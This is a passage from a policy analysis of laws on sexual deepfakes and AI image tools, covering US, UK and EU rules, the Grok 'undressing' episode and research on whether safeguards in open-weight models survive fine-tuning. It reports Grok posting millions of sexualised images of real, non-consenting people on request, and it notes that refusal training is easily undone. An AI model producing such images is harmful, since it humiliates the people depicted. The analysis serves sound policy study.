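In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of her voice. California's governor criticised the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. One let people sue over "materially deceptive" content about candidates and required a label on parodies. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content.

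Kohls challenged the laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He objected partly because the required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. He also thought California could fight false political claims by answering them. He rejected the platform law because it conflicted with section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

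Kohls had less success in Minnesota, which made it a crime to spread certain deepfakes in order to influence an election. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law but did not decide whether it was constitutional. She found that Kohls was not at risk of prosecution, because he made obvious parodies, and that a state legislator who had joined the case had waited too long to sue. X's owner challenged the law as unconstitutional in April 2025 in *X Corp. v. Ellison*, arguing that the threat of prosecution would lead platforms to remove lawful political speech.

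American courts have been more willing to uphold laws against sharing intimate images than bans on political deepfakes. Vermont's supreme court upheld one in 2019, and Minnesota's did in 2020. A private nude adds almost nothing to public debate, whereas criticism of candidates gets the First Amendment's strongest protection. Officials who enforce a ban on political deepfakes may also have a stake in the election. A candidate can answer a fake speech by publishing what she really said, but Anna gains much less by proving that a nude is fake. Those two state cases involved real images, so a court could still treat fake nudes differently, though the humiliation that concerned the judges is similar.

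Other countries give political speech less protection. Singapore bans online election advertising that contains realistic but false depictions of candidates, according to Abbas and colleagues. But courts in India and Mongolia have struck down broader rules on false information, partly because they were vague or gave officials too much power to decide what was true.

### Private chats and uncooperative sites

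To use the Take It Down Act, Anna must tell the platform where the picture is. She can do that for a public page, but not for a group chat she has never seen. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, the platform can't search it for copies either.

Websites can also ignore regulators in other countries. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has formally demanded information from 4chan and one of the other two sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, but the researchers found no evidence that any of the three was taking deepfakes down. If a government forces a site to close, its users may move. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. After Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements closed, but within months advertising had grown and more people were visiting offshore sites. *It Takes a Forum* concludes that action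 by one platform is necessary but not enough unless other providers do the same.

Some users also misunderstand the law. *It Takes a Forum* quotes a 4chan user who told others in August 2025 that AI pornography of celebrities was "still legal" in Britain. Making it was legal, but sharing it had been a crime since early 2024.

Removal also comes after somebody has seen the picture. If Tom sends it to six people in Anna's seminar, she still has to attend class with them after every platform has deleted it.

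### What a complaint makes possible

Once Ben posts the picture, Anna can give the police a web address and an account name, and tell them she never agreed. Investigators can then ask a court for that one account's records. The platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake, but nobody can undo a search of someone's bedroom.

South Korea's experience suggests that a sharing offence works much better when police actively enforce it. Abbas and colleagues report about 16 arrests from 793 reported deepfake sex crimes over three years, or 2%. In the first nine months of 2024, there were 812 reports and police caught 387 suspects, though the two sets of figures may not count arrests in the same way. The stricter law on possession and viewing passed only that September, so it cannot explain the change. Public anger and a dedicated police task force are more likely reasons. Many of the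 pictures had circulated in Telegram groups, where every member is a possible witness.

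## Can rules on the tool replace rules on the user?

Rules on sharing take effect only after somebody has sent the image, and rules on private generation are hard to enforce against someone using a laptop alone. A third option is to regulate whoever supplies the AI system. The European Union and Britain both passed such laws in 2026, after users of X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs on a huge scale. These laws can make a hosted service refuse such requests, but they do much less about models that people have already downloaded.

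### What Grok made

Users could reply to someone's photograph on X and ask Grok's public account to alter it, and Grok would post the result for everyone to see. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily describes a new editing feature that responded to requests such as "put her in a bikini". Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owned X at the time, shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

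The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each used software to estimate how many were sexual:

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
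| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains how the CCDH made its estimates. The CCDH classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images it sampled as sexualised, then scaled that share up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests about 23,000 in total. Even if the CCDH classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

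Neither total is a count of sexual deepfakes. The CCDH counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and neither estimate established who had consented. But many of the pictures plainly showed real women who had not consented, and some of these women said so in public replies.

X first blamed users, announcing that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January the company limited image-making on X to paying customers, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later it stopped the Grok account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes. The account then did not respond to most requests for bikini pictures, but it still made pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

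None of this applied to Grok's separate app and website. When Conger and colleagues published their article on 22 January, people could still generate sexual images there in private. X had restricted sharing but not private generation. This also hid the scale of the problem, because outsiders could estimate the number of images only while Grok was posting them publicly.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok. In Britain, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

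### A chatbot with one user

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search engines and services on which users can see one another's content. It therefore applied to the pictures Grok posted on X, but it did not clearly apply to a chatbot that answers one person. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a law firm's guide, explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it doesn't generate pornography.

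An app that makes sexual images fails the third condition, but that would not help Anna much, because the Act's rules for pornography services mostly aim to keep children out. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* reports that Ofcom acknowledged it lacked enough power to act against Grok's nudification feature. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers admitted that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI.

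Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to close the gap. It lets ministers rewrite almost any part of the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and give Ofcom the same powers over AI services that it has over social networks. The power is in force, but ministers have not yet used it. On 8 December 2026 they opened a seven-week consultation, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the consultation covers conversational AI, media generators and coding tools.

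A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such wide powers, which let ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulation. Hanson and Levitt argued that leaving the details until later would allow a full consultation and a quick response to new risks. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to criminalise developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, while the government favoured regulation.

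The new regulations will also have to deal with intent. Whether content is illegal often depends on what the person who made or posted it meant to do, and a chatbot has no intentions. In a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), one speaker asked ministers to remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content, so that companies could not use its absence to escape the rules.

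British duties on companies depend on what is illegal for users. In an earlier letter, Hanson and Levitt explained that the government planned to make creating a sexual deepfake, the offence in section 138, a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act. Companies have to work to prevent priority offences and cannot just wait for complaints. If ministers then bring chatbots under the Act, a hosted service would have to stop Tom from making the picture because making it is a crime. Without section 138, a picture he kept to himself would be legal and the company would have no such duty, so this rule on the tool could not replace the rule on the user.

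The power also does not cover a program that Tom runs offline on his laptop, because an "AI service" must be an internet service.

### The EU's new bans

The EU regulated the tool more directly by banning certain AI systems, whether or not their users commit a crime. The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal contained no such ban. After the Grok episode, the member states' governments and the European Parliament each added one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*).

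*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lists forbidden AI practices, to cover two kinds of material. The first is realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including material that is wholly synthetic.

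A company may not supply an AI system in either of these situations:

1. The system is intended to make such material.
2. The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result, without "significant technical modification", and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse.

A nudification website falls under the first rule, and a general image generator falls under the second if it will undress anyone on request. The generator's supplier can comply by cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, or watching for abuse. These measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. If users find a way around them, the supplier must respond as far as is reasonable for that system. A company that runs a hosted service can therefore be expected to do more than one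 that has released an open-weight model. A company that breaks Article 5 of the AI Act can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

The ban would cover a nude of Anna. It does not cover pictures of a partly undressed person in which no intimate parts show, so many of the Grok bikini pictures that helped bring about the law would have fallen outside it.

### Is someone at home outside the EU ban?

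The regulation also bans using an AI system to make this material, but only when a "deployer" does it on purpose. Tom is not a deployer because his use is personal, which is also why he has no duty to label a deepfake. So he does not break Article 5 by making the picture, whether he uses a website or his own laptop, or by sending it to Ben for fun. If he made deepfakes for paying customers, he would probably count as a deployer.

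The gap was probably deliberate, because the AI Act regulates products and the people who use them at work. The Act does not change national criminal law, so a Dutch prosecutor could still charge a man like Tom under the Netherlands' ban on making sexual images without consent. In a member state with no such offence, Tom would be free to make the picture, though the company that supplied the tool could face an enormous fine.

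There is a similar gap for amateur suppliers. Under the AI Act, a person places a system on the market only by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who uploads a free add-on as a hobby may therefore fall outside the ban, even if thousands of people download it. This gap could matter a great deal because Hawkins and colleagues found so many such add-ons. The sites that host the add-ons are usually businesses and would be easier to regulate.

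### Britain's offences for tools and models

Britain also uses criminal law against the tools. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. A tool is covered if a reasonable person would think it was for that use. Someone who supplies such a tool for use with consenting adults has a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent other uses.

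Tom could download a nudification tool without breaking this section, because having one is not an offence under it. But making or adapting one is an offence even if he never supplies it to anyone. If he adapted a model on his own laptop to produce nudes of Anna, he would probably commit a more serious crime than by making the picture itself, which carries at most six months in prison. Unlike creating the picture, adapting the tool can be tried by a jury, which makes it serious enough for an ordinary search warrant. A law aimed at suppliers could therefore let the police search some private users' homes.

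Section 72 goes further for CSAM. It covers anyone who makes, supplies or possesses a "CSA image-generator", which is anything made or adapted to create sexual images of children, including drawings of imaginary children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person can avoid conviction by proving that he had no reason to suspect what the file was, or that he received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* adds that ministers can permit organisations to hold such models for purposes such as testing. As of August 2026, section 72 was not yet in force.

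This possession offence applies earlier than any other rule on AI-made images, since someone could commit it before generating any images. The offence is easier to justify than a ban on possessing an ordinary image model, because a model adapted to produce child abuse images has almost no lawful use. It may also be easier to enforce than a ban on images. Hash matching can't find newly generated images, but everyone who downloads the same model gets an identical file. Hosting sites could compare the hashes of uploads with those of known abuse models, although altering a file would change its hash.

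| Rule | Status | Does it cover Tom on his own laptop? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on supplying systems | Applies since 2 December 2026 | No |
| EU ban on use by deployers | Applies since 2 December 2026 | No, if his use is personal |
| UK offence for nudification tools | In force since 29 June 2026 | Only if he makes, adapts or supplies one |
| UK offence for CSAM image-generators | Not in force in August 2026 | It would if he had such a model |
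| UK online safety duties for chatbots | Consultation opened 8 December 2026 | No |

### American laws and lawsuits

The Take It Down Act does not ban nudification tools, so American action against them has come mostly from states and cities. In 2025 Tennessee made it a felony to possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to make AI-generated CSAM, much like Britain's section 72. A California law passed the same year targets the companies that keep deepfake pornography services running. If a company keeps serving such a site for 30 days after proper notice, the law presumes it knows that it is helping to provide deepfake pornography.

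In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used older laws to sue the operators of 16 nudification websites for unfair business practices. Together, the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By summer 2025, ten of them had gone offline or stopped accepting visitors from California. One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop operating such sites. This is a good result for one city's lawyers, but nobody knows how many visitors went to other sites.

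The Grok episode led to lawsuits over a general-purpose tool. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her, and California's attorney general ordered the company to stop producing such material. xAI may rely on section 230 as a defence, but that defence is weaker for Grok than for an ordinary social network, because the company's own model made the picture from a user's photograph and a sentence. American courts have not settled whether section 230 applies in such cases.

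### Few suppliers, many users

The Grok figures are the best evidence for regulating suppliers. Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, and anyone determined to find one could. MrDeepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak. Grok made millions of images in days because it let ordinary users of a social network undress people for free with a one-sentence request. One company's decision in January stopped most of the public images faster than police could have prosecuted even a few hundred users.

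Some users may have moved to Grok's app, where nobody could count them, instead of giving up. Posting on other sites kept rising after MrDeepfakes closed. But many people who ask a chatbot for a bikini picture because everyone else is doing it would probably not install special software to get one. Rules on large hosted services work best against these casual users.

Rules on the tool work less well against a site whose whole business is nudification. Its operator may be anonymous or live in a country that won't cooperate. Section 99 covers British citizens and companies acting abroad, but a foreign operator faces little risk from it unless he travels. Regulators can still reach the payment, hosting and advertising companies that serve him.

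### Can a safeguard survive a download?

For open-weight models, rules on suppliers can work only if developers can build safeguards that still hold after users alter the model. The usual method, training a model to refuse, leaves the underlying ability in place, so the refusals are often easy to undo. Keeping the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the ability, is more durable.

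O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models what was missing. Filtering withstood training on as many as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. It did not harm the models' other abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it the text, for example through a search tool.

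The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a leading open-weight model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which means it failed about twice as many tasks. But the previous version had scored only 33%, so removing the material reversed about a sixth of the gain between versions.

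Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out than biological weapons knowledge. Someone who understands how programs work can find out how they break, and a company that wants to sell a good programming model can't remove that understanding. The test measured only the model as Moonshot made it, so it does not show how much of the lost skill a determined user could restore.

Images present the same difficulty. A developer can't prevent deepfakes of Anna by removing her from the training data, because she was almost certainly never in it. A model that can generate naked bodies needs only one photograph of her face, so the developer would have to remove nearly all nudity from the data. Stability AI did roughly that in November 2022 for version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion. Users complained, and within weeks the company loosened the filter in the next version. People who wanted explicit images could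 also keep using version 1.5, which they already had.

For CSAM, a more limited option is for developers to train a model on pictures of children or on adult sexual images, but not on both, so that it can't combine the two. Regulators could reasonably ask this of new image models, and most users would lose little. It wouldn't affect old models, which will remain good enough to make convincing abuse images even as new ones improve.

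### Lawful uses and the power to refuse

A filter that stops deepfakes will also stop some pictures that harm nobody. An artist may want a realistic nude of a person who doesn't exist, a doctor may need an illustration of a breast examination, and a couple may want pictures of themselves. The EU's regulation doesn't cover images of people who are not identifiable, and it expressly allows medical applications and systems that obtain consent. But most companies will block too much, because they risk a fine of millions for letting a deepfake through and no penalty for refusing the artist. Moonshot's filtering similarly limits security staff who test their own systems, and blocking software in 3D printers would have the same weakness.

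Supporters of these rules can answer that a refusal is a mild penalty. The artist can still draw or use another tool, and has no criminal record. No police officer has to look at anybody's computer. This argument is persuasive while people have a choice of tools, but less so if every large company adopts the same cautious filter, because people who can't run their own model would then have no other tool to use.

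People may also object to private companies deciding what others can make. X changed its rules twice in about a week in January 2026, and users discovered by trial and error that a bikini was forbidden while a leotard was not. Companies would still have that power if the tools were left unregulated, since X wrote those rules without any new law requiring them. A statute can at least define what companies must refuse, as the EU's does by listing the parts of the body it covers. Governments could also require companies to explain refusals and offer an appeal, which would help the artist more than a broad promise that lawful uses remain legal.

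Rules on the tool burden open developers more than large companies. A large company can pay people to test its model and lawyers to document the testing. A volunteer who releases a small image model for free can't, and also can't monitor how people use it after release. The British offence carries three years in prison and requires the accused to prove that they took all reasonable steps. Fear of prosecution could discourage people from releasing harmless models and leave image generation to a few companies that see every prompt.

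Both laws leave room to avoid this. The British test is what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, and few people would think a general image model was for undressing women. The EU excuses a supplier if misuse requires significant technical modification. The regulation doesn't define "significant", and how far the ban reaches open-weight models may depend on how regulators interpret it. If they judge a modification by the effort it takes, most open image models would need built-in safeguards, because adapting a model to a particular person takes only minutes. Developers could release almost any model that doesn't produce banned images before it is modified if regulators instead consider how much the modification changes what the model can do.
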